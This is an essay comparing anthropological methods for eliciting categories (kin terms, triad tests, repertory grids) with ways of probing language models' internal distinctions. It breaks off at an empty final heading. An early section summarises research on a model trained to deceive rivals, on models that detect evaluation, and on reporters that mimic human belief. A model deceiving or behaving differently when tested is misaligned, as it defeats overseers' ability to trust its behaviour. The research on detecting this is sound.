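# Eliciting a model's own category scheme without imposing human labels

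## What it means to recover a model's own categories

A category scheme is the set of distinctions by which a person, a community or a model groups things as the same or different. Two schemes can divide the same things very differently. Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* describes how K'ekchi Maya corn farmers sort soils mainly into good earth and bad earth, depending on whether corn will do well there. Soil scientists surveying a field record the soil's texture and match its colour against a book of standard samples. A visitor who went through the colour book with the farmers would probably get an answer for every page, but might not learn that the farmers judge soil mainly by how well corn will grow in it.

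Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, have category schemes too. A model answers one request and refuses another, or treats two differently worded questions as the same. These distinctions formed during training, as an automatic procedure adjusted billions of numbers to make the model predict text well and, later, to make its answers earn good ratings. Nobody wrote them in, and they need not match the distinctions people draw. Recovering a model's own categories means finding out which distinctions it draws without assuming that they match human categories.

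Overseers, the people who decide whether a model is safe to use, care about a few of these distinctions in particular. If they could find where a model separates true from false, they could detect when it asserts something it internally represents as false. If a model separates tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Google already relies on readings of this kind to detect harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors that monitor the model's internal signals for misuse, with help for cyberattacks as the test case. Existing designs performed worse when inputs went from short to long, although the length of a request has little to do with whether it is malicious.

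### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), the list is 8,192 numbers long. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which researchers think some property varies, with true statements towards one end, for example, and false ones towards the other.

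The standard way to look for a direction is a supervised probe: a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, using labels that people supplied. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the recipe. Somebody picks a concept and a rule that gives each text a label, perhaps 1 for true and 0 for false. The researcher runs the texts through the model, stores the activations and fits the classifier to predict the labels. If the probe is linear, it computes

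score = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the activation, *w* is an equally long list of weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until the texts labelled true score high and the others low. The weights *w* then give the direction.

Probes take little compute and are often very accurate. But as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for. They also detect correlation, so a probe may find a property in the activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. One way is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

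### When two labels coincide

Accuracy hides another problem, as an invented example shows. An overseer wants a truth probe for a chatbot and collects statements, each paired with the user who would read it. The statements are easy and the users well informed, so every user would approve of the true statements and reject the false ones. The first two rows below show cases like these, and the last two show cases that never appear in the overseer's data.

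| Statement | The user | True? | Would the user approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water | knows this | yes | yes |
| Spiders have six legs | knows better | no | no |
| Bats can see | thinks bats are blind | yes | no |
| Bats are blind | thinks bats are blind | no | yes |

Suppose the chatbot's activations carry both truth, *t*, and approval, *u*, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the probe's score is *w*ₜ*t* + *w*ᵤ*u*. In the labelled data *t* and *u* are always equal, so the score is (*w*ₜ + *w*ᵤ)*t*, and any weights with a positive sum sort the data perfectly, even if the probe uses only truth or only approval. For the two bat statements, *u* = −*t* and the score becomes (*w*ₜ − *w*ᵤ)*t*, so the probe gets both right if it gives truth more weight than approval and both wrong if it gives truth less.

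The labels cannot determine which probe the overseer gets. Common fitting methods favor small weights, so the probe tends to track whichever property spreads the activations further apart. If training has left approval more prominent than truth inside this chatbot, the overseer gets a probe that detects approval but still matches every truth label.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the same problem for a more powerful system. Their imaginary AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, learns to answer people's questions about the scene. One possible reporter translates the AI's internal model of the room into answers. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers as long as people judge the training scenes correctly, but their answers differ when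 somebody tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because only the second reporter reproduces them, and training rewards it for doing so. A deeper difficulty the paper raises is that the AI's internal model might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond".

When two labels always coincide in the data used to fit a probe, the probe may track either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes, an overlap Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Probes were measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and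 0 is exactly backwards. In a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals every time, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Because the two labels are opposites on rival trials, the first probe's score of 0.006 for truth is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

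This result has limitations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the input rather than anything like a belief. Ally-fitted probes also don't always flip. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.056 after one training run and 0.815 after another with a different step size and batch size. In the second run, the model had learned to give rivals one fixed answer.

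Ying and colleagues found a case close to the invented example. They trained probes on five sorts of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), and each probe worked well on the other four. Then they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected, and the probes' scores fell to around 0.55. The probes did about as badly when the model had switched its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so a general truth direction exists in the activations, even though training on a single labelled set had not found it. However, steering along that direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along narrower directions improved them, so the model may not use the general direction even though people can read it.

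A probe that seems to separate tests from ordinary use may be detecting layout, since test questions mostly look like exam papers and ordinary requests mostly don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real chats, and then had another model rewrite the chats in benchmark style. The probe flagged 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, but none of the test items laid out as conversation. After Devbunova retrained it on all four combinations of purpose and layout, false alarms fell to 7.2% and it caught every conversational test item. This is encouraging, but the new test items came from the same four collections as the training data, so the probe may have learned features specific to those collections. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the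 best of ten probes had a median score of only 0.661 across four benchmarks.

The remedy each time is to add examples where the competing labels disagree, but this works only for competing labels that somebody has thought of. Devbunova controlled for layout, but any other differences between exam questions and chats remained in the data.

### The rebellion at Yale

Anthropologists had met this problem decades earlier in studying people. George Peter Murdock, at Yale, compared 250 societies in a 1949 book and 564 in a 1957 survey. He left most of the coding to graduate students. One of them, Jack Roberts, remembered going through ethnographies (book-length descriptions of single societies) to decide what kind of house walls and what kind of marriage each society had. According to Boster, the students rebelled because they felt that the codes poorly reflected how members of a society understood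 themselves.

Charles Frake, who was at Yale in those years, explained the complaint to the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition in *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake*, recorded in 1977. Linguists had learned not to force the categories of Latin grammar onto every new language, and the students wanted the same rule for cultures: "You have to find out what their categories are." Frake (1962) had argued more formally, in *The ethnographic study of cognitive systems*, that an investigator who orders observations only by preconceived categories obscures the real content of a culture. Better training for observers did not solve the problem. Colby, Fernandez and Kronenfeld (1981), in *Toward a convergence of cognitive and symbolic anthropology*, recall that when anthropologists revisited peoples whom colleagues had already described, their accounts clashed even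 on basic matters such as residence patterns. The new field took the name ethnoscience from a course Harold Conklin taught on how people classify plants and animals.

Ward Goodenough, another of the Yale group, defined a society's culture in 1957 as "whatever it is one has to know or believe" to behave in ways its members accept. By this definition, a description of a culture is good enough if a stranger who followed it could pass as a native. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard for AI research when they define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour. The standard is demanding but has a gap, because both of Christiano's reporters would meet it as long as nobody tampered with the camera.

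The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms *etic* and *emic* for the two points of view, and *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces them to the study of speech sounds. Phonetics records differences in sound whether or not speakers care about them, while phonemics keeps only the differences that matter to speakers of one language. English speakers treat *r* and *l* as separate sounds because *rip* and *lip* are different words, but they count a Scot's *r* and a Londoner's *r* as the same sound, however different the two are. Pike dropped the "phon-" and applied the distinction to all behaviour. An etic description uses a classification the researcher devised in advance, as Murdock's coders did. An emic description sets out the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant, whether or not they are aware of doing so.

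Pike thought the etic grid was itself the emic scheme of the scientific community, rather than neutral. So the categories that a fieldworker or an AI researcher brings to a study also belong to somebody's scheme.

Marvin Harris, an anthropologist and strong advocate of etic description, doubted that fieldworkers could obtain emic descriptions without influencing them, because the ethnographer "teaches the informant how to teach the ethnographer to think" in the right terms. Harris also distrusted what people say about themselves. Farmers in southern India said they fed male and female calves alike, but the males died far more often, in a place that had no use for male draught animals. Both worries apply to chatbots, and the first is probably more serious for them, since a chatbot learned to talk from human writing and can supply whatever vocabulary the questioner seems to want.

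### Four places where the investigator gets in

Like Murdock, the rebels still favored a systematic approach. Boster notes how odd it was that they believed cultures might differ without limit, and just as firmly that the right formal procedure would recover each culture's scheme intact. Four terms from the procedures that they and later anthropologists used recur below.

- In a triad test, the informant sees three items and picks the one most different from the other two.
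- A contrast set is a group of terms that exclude one another under a shared, more general term, as *oak* and *pine* do under *tree*. (Componential analysis breaks such a set down into the features that tell its members apart.)
- In a pile sort, the informant puts items into groups by similarity.
- In a free list, the informant names every member of a domain that comes to mind, a domain being a bounded set of items that the researcher studies together, such as plants or kin terms.

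*Revisiting the pile sort method of user research* (UXmatters, 2014) describes a study in which Susan Weller combined free listing with pile sorting. She asked 20 women in urban Guatemala to list all the illnesses they could think of, wrote the 27 most frequent on cards, and had 24 other women sort the cards into piles by similarity. Although the women named the illnesses and made the piles themselves, a researcher's own categories can enter this kind of study, or a study of a language model, at the same four points.

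1. The choice of items. The women supplied the illnesses, but Weller decided that the domain was illness, and the cut at 27 removed whatever only a few women had named. In the invented example, the choice of well-informed users was enough to make truth and approval indistinguishable.

2. The question or contrast put. "Sort these by similarity" leaves the basis of sorting to the informant, and "sort these by how dangerous they are" does not. A supervised probe is closer to the second instruction, because its labels fix the contrast before the model has processed a word.

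3. The form the answer must take. If each card can go into only one pile, an illness that belongs with two groups has to lose one of them. A linear probe returns one number per text, measured along one straight line. If a model holds a distinction in some other shape, the probe will flatten it or miss it, and Devbunova grants that the linear probes in that study leave this possibility open.

4. The naming of the result. Pile sorts yield a map on which illnesses that many women grouped together lie close to each other, and the analyst has to say what the clusters have in common. Directions come without names too. Researchers found one that governs whether a model refuses a request, and often assumed that it also stood for harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction for harmfulness itself. Steering along that one can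 make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal and leave the model's judgement of harm where it was.

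## English kin terms and the triad test

Most English speakers know who their uncles are but would struggle to define the word. Componential analysis, which Goodenough and Floyd Lounsbury independently set out in 1956, looks for the definition by comparing the word with the others in its contrast set. In the encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis*, Goodenough defines an uncle as a relative by blood or marriage with five attributes, and shows that *uncle* becomes the wrong word if any one of them changes. (Ego is the anthropologists' name for the person whose relatives they are describing.)

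| Attribute of an uncle | Change it, and the word becomes |
|---|---|
| male | aunt |
| two genealogical steps from ego | great-uncle |
| not in ego's direct line | grandfather |
| in an older generation than ego | nephew |
| no link by marriage, except in the older generation | wife's uncle or husband's uncle |

An analyst can check this definition by asking speakers what they would call each relative on a long list. But a definition can pass that check without being the one speakers use. A speaker might think of uncles as "my parents' brothers and the men my aunts married", which covers the same men without mentioning steps or lines.

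### Two schemes for the same words

In the early 1960s, two pairs of anthropologists analysed the small set of American English terms for blood relatives and arrived at different schemes. They chose English so that readers could check the results against their own sense of the language.

Anthony Wallace and John Atkins published their analysis of English kin terms in 1960. Boster lists the steps: record the terms, spell out which relatives each one covers, find two or more dimensions on which the terms differ, define each term by its values on those dimensions, and state the structure of the whole set. Finding the dimensions depends most on the analyst's judgement. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade chose different ones in 1964, and the difference can be seen in the terms that can apply to male relatives.

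| Term | Wallace and Atkins | Romney and D'Andrade |
|---|---|---|
| grandfather | lineal, two generations up | direct, two generations away, senior |
| father | lineal, one generation up | direct, one generation away, senior |
| son | lineal, one generation down | direct, one generation away, junior |
| grandson | lineal, two generations down | direct, two generations away, junior |
| brother | colineal, ego's generation | direct, same generation |
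| uncle | colineal, above ego | collateral, one generation away, senior |
| nephew | colineal, below ego | collateral, one generation away, junior |
| cousin | ablineal, any generation | collateral, same generation |

Wallace and Atkins distinguish three degrees of lineality, meaning closeness to ego's line of descent. Ancestors and descendants are lineal, brothers, uncles and nephews are colineal, and cousins are ablineal. Romney and D'Andrade distinguish only two, and put brothers in the direct group with fathers and sons.

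The other difference is how they treat generation. Wallace and Atkins order relatives from the oldest generation to the youngest, with grandfather at the top and grandson four generations below. Romney and D'Andrade count how many generations each relative is from ego, in either direction, and treat seniority separately. Grandfather and grandson are then alike in being two generations away. They are also reciprocal terms, so if Tom is Sam's grandfather, Sam is Tom's grandson.

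Romney and D'Andrade's notation makes the likeness between reciprocal kin terms easy to see. They wrote each relationship as a path, with + for a step to a parent, − for a step to a child, 0 for a step to a sibling, and *m*, *f* or *a* for a male, a female or a person of either sex. A mother's brother's son is *a+f0m−m*. A grandfather is *a+a+m*, and the same path from the grandfather's end is *m−a−a*, a grandchild. Boster thinks this suits kinship better than a list of attributes does, because an uncle is always somebody's uncle. The notation can also be very compact, with one expression covering all 40 paths that a single Chiricahua Apache kin term can refer to. But analysts who write reciprocals as one path read in two directions will be inclined to group them together, whether or not speakers do.

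Both schemes give every relative the right English word, so we can't choose between them by looking at how people use the words. The overseer in the invented example had the same problem, because the labels fitted a truth probe and an approval probe equally well.

### How many analyses fit?

Burling, in *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964), observed that some anthropologists had noticed the possibility of alternative solutions but that, as far as he knew, none had considered how many there could be. An analysis has to separate every term from every other by at least one component. That is a weak requirement, as a count for eight terms shows. There are 127 ways to split eight terms into two groups. If the analyst then splits each group, and goes on until every term stands alone, the number of possible trees is

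13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 135,135

An analyst could also use three yes-or-no features that each divide the whole set. In Harold Conklin's analysis of Hanunóo, a Philippine language, eight pronouns fill every combination of including or excluding the speaker, including or excluding the hearer, and having minimal membership or not. There are 840 ways to arrange eight terms like that. These figures cover only the groupings, and the analyst must still decide what each split means. Burling added complications that push the number of possibilities towards infinity. A word may have two meanings, some combinations of features may have no word, a feature may take more than two values, and an analysis may include features it doesn't need.

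*American Anthropologist 1964*, a collection of summaries from Public Anthropology, gives one of Burling's examples. An analyst might divide trees into evergreens and others, and define an evergreen as a tree with needles. But a cedar doesn't really have needles, and it isn't leafy either. It is also unclear what separates a hemlock from a spruce in the mind of someone who uses both words. Burling asked whether analysts find something that exists in the language ("God's truth") or devise rules that happen to work ("hocus-pocus"), and he leaned heavily towards the latter. He advised anthropologists to settle for rules that predict which word people will use.

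Dell Hymes replied that the total matters only if every solution is equally likely. People in a culture ask particular questions when they sort things, and a fieldworker who discovers those questions can ignore most of the 135,135 trees. Burling accepted the point about sorting. But Hymes's reply mostly shifts the difficulty, because the fieldworker now has to find the right questions without suggesting them.

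Burling had used Frake's analysis of disease terms among the Subanun of Mindanao as an example of an incomplete analysis that might have hundreds of alternatives. Frake was among those who wanted to test analyses against behaviour. He seems to have cared less about the distinction between God's truth and hocus-pocus, since another anthropologist, Eugene Hammel, wrote that he suspected, "like Frake", that God's truth *is* hocus-pocus. Burling wasn't satisfied and asked for a full analysis of a vocabulary other than kinship or pronouns, suggesting American folk names for trees. He said an analysis that admitted no alternatives would prove him wrong.

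Wallace and Atkins had already granted much of this. In their terms, an analysis has structural reality if it predicts usage and psychological reality if it matches how people think. They believed that ethnographers could only approximate the second. Goodenough, analysing a larger set of American kin terms in 1965, was his own informant and rejected analyses that "just didn't sit right". The argument was still going two decades later. *Kinship semantics* (Wierzbicka, 1987) proposed defining kin terms only through meanings that all languages have words for, to avoid both the surplus of analyses and the bias of "ethnographer's English".

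### The test at the high school

Romney and D'Andrade also thought that several analyses would usually fit, so they spelled out what theirs implied about how alike people find two terms. If a term's meaning is made up of components, people should find two terms more alike when they share more components.

Romney and D'Andrade tried this in three ways. When people listed relatives freely, they tended to recall the terms in pairs. Ratings of the terms on a semantic differential, a set of scales between opposite adjectives, gave weaker support, with many discrepancies that the analysis didn't explain. The triad test gave the clearest result. Eight terms for male relatives make (8 × 7 × 6) / 6 = 56 triads, and for each one Romney and D'Andrade asked 116 high school students, "Which term is most different from the other two?"

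For the triad *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson*, Wallace and Atkins's ladder puts grandfather and father one rung apart and grandson far below both, so grandson should be the odd one out. In Romney and D'Andrade's scheme, grandfather differs from grandson only in seniority and from father only in distance from ego, while father and grandson differ in both. So grandfather shouldn't be the odd one out, but counting components doesn't determine whether father or grandson should be.

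The students judged reciprocal terms such as grandfather and grandson to be more alike than terms from neighbouring generations such as grandfather and father. Boster rightly reports this as a success for Romney and D'Andrade's model, although counting components alone would have allowed either answer. The students apparently gave distance from ego more weight than seniority, which the model did not require. Other triads also supported the model. The pairs that students matched most often differed in just one component on Romney and D'Andrade's analysis, and sometimes in more than one on Wallace and Atkins's.

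### From choices to a map

To combine the answers, the researcher treats each choice of an odd one out as a vote for the two terms left behind. The similarity of terms *i* and *j* is then

*s*ᵢⱼ = (times people left *i* and *j* together) / (times *i* and *j* appeared in the same triad)

With eight terms, each pair appears in six triads, so 116 students make 696 judgements involving that pair. The full test reduces 6,496 answers to 28 numbers, one for each pair.

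An invented test with four terms and ten people is small enough to work through by hand. It has four triads.

| Triad | Choices of the odd one out |
|---|---|
| grandfather, grandson, father | father 7, grandson 2, grandfather 1 |
| grandfather, grandson, son | son 7, grandfather 2, grandson 1 |
| grandfather, father, son | grandfather 7, son 2, father 1 |
| grandson, father, son | grandson 7, father 2, son 1 |

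Grandfather and grandson appear together in the first two triads, which gives people 20 chances to leave them together. They did so 7 + 7 = 14 times, so the pair's similarity is 14/20 = 0.70. The same calculation for the other pairs fills in a similarity matrix.

| | grandfather | grandson | father | son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| grandson | 0.70 | – | 0.10 | 0.20 |
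| father | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 |
| son | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | – |

Multidimensional scaling turns such a matrix into a map on which similar terms lie close together. One simple way to get target distances is to subtract each similarity from 1, which gives 0.30 for the two reciprocal pairs, 0.80 for grandfather–father and grandson–son, and 0.90 for the remaining two. A program gives the four points starting positions, compares the distances on the map with the targets, moves the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeats until it can't improve. Here a rectangle measuring 0.30 by 0.80 fits well. Grandfather and grandson sit at the two ends of one short side, and father and son at the two ends of the other. The diagonals are √(0.30² + 0.80²) ≈ 0.85, slightly short of the 0.90 target.

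A common measure of the overall mismatch is stress:

stress = √( Σ(*d* − *δ*)² / Σ*d*² )

where *d* is a distance on the map and *δ* is its target. The rectangle's stress is about 0.04. Some versions of the method need only keep the distances in the right order, and by that standard the rectangle fits perfectly.

Real maps are rarely so tidy. *Biology, Society, or Choice* mapped how similar people judged twelve kinds of explanation for behaviour to be, and the map had a stress of 0.21. This was well below the figure for random data of the same size, but no simple rule fixes what counts as a good fit. Adding dimensions can always lower the stress, so the researcher has to decide when to stop. Romney and D'Andrade used three, and matched them to reciprocity, generational difference and lineality. That agreement with their scheme is encouraging, but a close fit by itself would not be very impressive,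 because eight points in three dimensions have 18 free coordinates, ignoring the map's position and orientation, and only 28 similarities to fit.

Pooling the answers can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the students always set father apart from grandfather and grandson, and the other half always set grandson apart. The pooled matrix would be the same as if every student had chosen between the two at random. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto suspected that Americans might have several kinship schemes, varying with age and sex, but a single map of 116 students' pooled answers could not have shown them.

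Romney and D'Andrade had a scheme before they collected the judgements. Boster regrets that later anthropologists mostly built their models directly from similarity judgements, and so no longer routinely tested them against separately collected data.

### "My grandfather"

Boster also thinks the famous result "hangs on a fairly slender thread". Given *grandfather*, *father* and *grandson*, most American English speakers will pick father as the odd one out. Given *my grandfather*, *my father* and *my grandson*, Boster writes, most will pick my grandson, as Wallace and Atkins's scheme predicts. This is because *my* turns attention from the relationship to the person, and grandfathers and fathers are mature men while a grandson is a youngster.

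Boster gives no sample, counts or citation for the reversal, so it rests on a native speaker's intuition. The intuition is plausible, and anyone with a class of students could test it in ten minutes.

If it is right, repeating the original test with more students would not help, because they would all answer the bare-word question. In some languages a fieldworker could not ask that question. Writing in 1956 about Truk, an island group in Micronesia, Goodenough cited every kin term in its "my" form, because some of the words don't signify kin without a possessive and others never occur without one.

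English speakers may well have both distinctions and use whichever suits the question, so neither wording is necessarily the biased one. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, in *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology* (1978), argued that cognitive psychologists observe differences in what people do in two or more very similar tasks, and only infer what is in their heads. On this view, using both wordings is more informative than using either alone, provided the researcher knows which task the informants thought they were doing.

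### Kelly's grid

A triad test records a choice but not the reason for it. The repertory grid, which comes from the psychologist George Kelly's theory of personal constructs, also records the reason. Karapanos and Martens (2008), in *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, describe its use in product design studies. A participant sees three items that the researcher picked and names, in their own words, a property that two share and the third lacks. The answer becomes a scale, often with two poles such as "easy to use" and "hard to use", and the participant rates every item on it, usually in seven or nine steps.

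The two poles come from Kelly, who held that people perceive the world through dichotomies. Karapanos and Martens came to doubt this because participants often needed prompting before they produced a real opposite. Some gave pairs such as "easy" and "powerful", but a product can be both, and then it has no proper place on the scale. They argue that such scales must distort the ratings, but they tested pairs that seemed more like real opposites, such as "practical" and "impractical". Fourteen people rated three product concepts on four scales. If the poles were true opposites, ratings for one should fall exactly as ratings for the other rise. On all four scales, a two-dimensional model fitted better than a one-dimensional model.

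The study was small, and the distortion was probably modest for these scales, since a single dimension still accounted for 75% to 90% of the variance in the ratings. But the same problem could affect linear probes, which also give every item one number on a line between two poles.

Triads have one advantage over such ratings because people compare the items directly. Karapanos and Martens cite an experiment in which people judged the quality of a set of images mixed into a larger set of mostly good or mostly bad ones. The other images noticeably affected people's judgements, except when they compared images directly with one another.

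### Items, wording and axes

In a triad test, people only make comparisons, but the researcher still decides what they compare. All eight of Romney and D'Andrade's terms were for male relatives, so sex could not show up as a dimension, however much it matters to English speakers. Pelto objected to this, but Sara Nerlove and Michael Burton reanalysed the data with other techniques in 1972 and concluded that the full set of terms would have given the same results with sex added. Omitting step-relatives mattered more. In *Cognitive aspects of step-terms in American kinship* (1999), Widmer, Romney and Boyd added them and asked college students to judge similarity. The distinction between blood relatives and step-relatives proved crucial, and no analysis of the 1964 answers could have found it. The researcher can also impose the boundary of the domain. On Truk, the word for whale belongs with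 most of the things that English speakers call fish, so a fieldworker who brought a list of mammals would have split a local category before asking any questions.

Wording matters even when informants give their own reasons. In one repertory grid study by Karapanos and Martens, 67% of the scales paired a word with its plain negation, and 16% paired words that weren't opposites at all. In a similar study by other researchers, the figures were 35% and 39%. Karapanos and Martens attribute the difference partly to the instructions, because the experimenters asked for evaluation in the first study and for design ideas in the second. They also note that the prototypes differed, so the instructions may not explain all of it.

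Someone then has to interpret the map. Scaling fixes the distances between points but not the direction of the axes, so we could rotate the rectangle of four kin terms to any angle without changing the fit. If we lay its long side horizontally, the horizontal axis separates father and son from grandfather and grandson. A follower of Romney and D'Andrade would label that axis "distance from ego", but "lives in the same house" would fit the four points just as well. Cluster labels need the same care. *Biology, Society, or Choice* labels one of its three groups "sociocultural", although the group also includes childhood experience. With American kin terms, any English-speaking reader can at least object that a label sounds wrong, but when researchers give the same kind of test to a language model, the only native speaker they can ask is the model.

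## Language models choosing the odd one out

Romney and D'Andrade's eight kin terms made only 56 triads, so they could ask about all of them. Larger domains soon make that impossible. THINGS, a database for research on how people perceive and think about objects, covers 1,854 of them, from almonds to satellites. These make

(1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852) / 6 ≈ 1.06 billion triads

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two models about 4.7 million triads of objects, or 0.44% of all possible ones. About 12,340 online workers had already answered the same triads. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short description, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the workers had. Both models are long out of date, but the method works with any model that can choose the odd one out.

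The objects make 1.7 million pairs, and each pair appeared only about eight times on average. That was too few for Du and colleagues to score pairs by counting votes, as researchers do with kin terms. They needed a method that could use a model's choices about lemons and carrots to predict its choices about limes and parsnips.

### Fitting the embedding

The solution is an embedding, which gives every object a list of numbers. The program starts with 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 for each object. To get the similarity of objects *i* and *j*, it multiplies their lists position by position and adds up the products, which we can write as *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ. The predicted probability that a third object, *k*, is the odd one out is then

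P(*k* is odd) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

In an invented example with two dimensions, a lemon is (2, 0), a carrot (1.5, 0) and a spoon (0.5, 1). The similarities are 3 for lemon–carrot, 1 for lemon–spoon and 0.75 for carrot–spoon. Putting these into the formula gives the spoon an 81% chance of being the odd one out, the carrot 11% and the lemon 8%.

The program compares such predictions with the choices the model actually made, and adjusts the numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

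loss = −Σ log P(choice made) + *λ* Σ *x*

The first part falls as the actual choices become more probable. The second part adds up all the numbers in the embedding, none of which may be negative, and multiplies the sum by a small constant *λ* (0.004 for ChatGPT-3.5), so a number stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough. Du and colleagues ran the program repeatedly, removed near-duplicate dimensions and kept the 66 with the largest totals.

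The embedding predicted 56.7% of the ChatGPT-3.5 choices held back for testing, where guessing would get 33.3%. The highest score it could be expected to reach was about 65%, because the model didn't always give the same answer when asked the same question again. For Gemini the embedding reached 63.4% out of a possible 74%, and for people 64.1% out of 67%. So the choices have a good deal of structure, and the embeddings capture most of it.

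Du and colleagues chose the number 66 to make comparison easier, rather than discovering it in the models. An earlier study had found 66 dimensions in the human answers. That many was enough for the models too, since predictions stopped improving at around 60.

The ban on negative numbers matters more. We can rotate a multidimensional scaling map of kin terms freely, but rotating this embedding would usually push some numbers below zero, so the axes are largely fixed. But they are fixed by Du and colleagues' assumption that each object has either none or some amount of each property, and none of most properties. A scale running from cold to hot doesn't fit that pattern, so the program would have to represent it as two dimensions. ChatGPT-3.5's embedding does have one dimension for frozen treats and another for hot drinks, but we can't tell from this whether the model treats temperature as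 one distinction or two.

### Naming 66 dimensions

The program outputs the dimensions without names. For the two models, ten of the paper's authors looked at photographs of the top twelve objects on each dimension and wrote labels of one or two words. The lead authors then chose a name for each dimension. The labelers used photographs even for ChatGPT-3.5, which was trained only on text.

They judged 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions easy to interpret, along with 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones. They could make no sense of dimensions fitted to random data, so they were not just imagining the patterns they labelled. But "easy to interpret" here means that a single label fits. Any ChatGPT-3.5 grouping with no human counterpart would most likely be among the six hard dimensions, and those got ordinary labels too.

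In the main comparison, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Du and colleagues call this strong, but the threshold is fairly loose, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

The mismatches are at least as interesting as the matches when looking for a model's own categories. ChatGPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and vegetables from fruit, while the human embedding had broader dimensions for animals and food. Gemini had an insect dimension that combined two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting". The human embedding also had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had.

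In ChatGPT-3.5's case, the colours are missing because the model was given descriptions of what each kind of object is, and these often leave out colour. Du and colleagues accept that descriptions of the particular photographs would have brought its answers closer to people's. Language models may also have a more general weakness with sensory features. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models fell short on the features people know through the senses and movement. However, Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red.

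### One model, three tasks

If a model has a settled category scheme, different ways of asking about it should give similar results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this using three tasks with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools.

- In feature listing, people or models wrote down properties of each item, such as "has a shell". People or models then judged whether each property was true of every item.
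- In the triad task, they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- In the rating task, they scored the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

Each task produced a map of the 30 items. To compare two maps, Suresh and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in distances matched, where 1 is a perfect fit. The model was GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

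| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triads | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Feature lists and ratings | 0.84 | under 0.5 |
| Triads and ratings | 0.72 | under 0.5 |

The human figures are higher even though different people did each task. Belgian students had listed the features in Dutch years earlier, and American online workers did the other two tasks in English. GPT-3's feature lists matched the human ratings (0.89) much better than they matched GPT-3's own ratings.

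Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable core of concepts behind its behaviour. This may be too strong, because most of the inconsistency comes from the rating task, and GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The agreement among the human results is also partly due to the choice of items. Any two maps that separate reptiles from tools will match fairly well, and the human triads and ratings showed little structure within those two groups.

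A later study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found evidence of consistency instead. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B a few descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description whose word it had to supply. They used the model's activations to calculate how similar its internal representations of the THINGS objects were to one another, and repeated this with different examples. The pattern of similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after a single example and at 0.97 with the pattern after 24. The internal structure therefore hardly depended on which other words came first, but this was tested only within one task, and the disagreement Suresh and colleagues found was between tasks.

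### Instruction tuning and written answers

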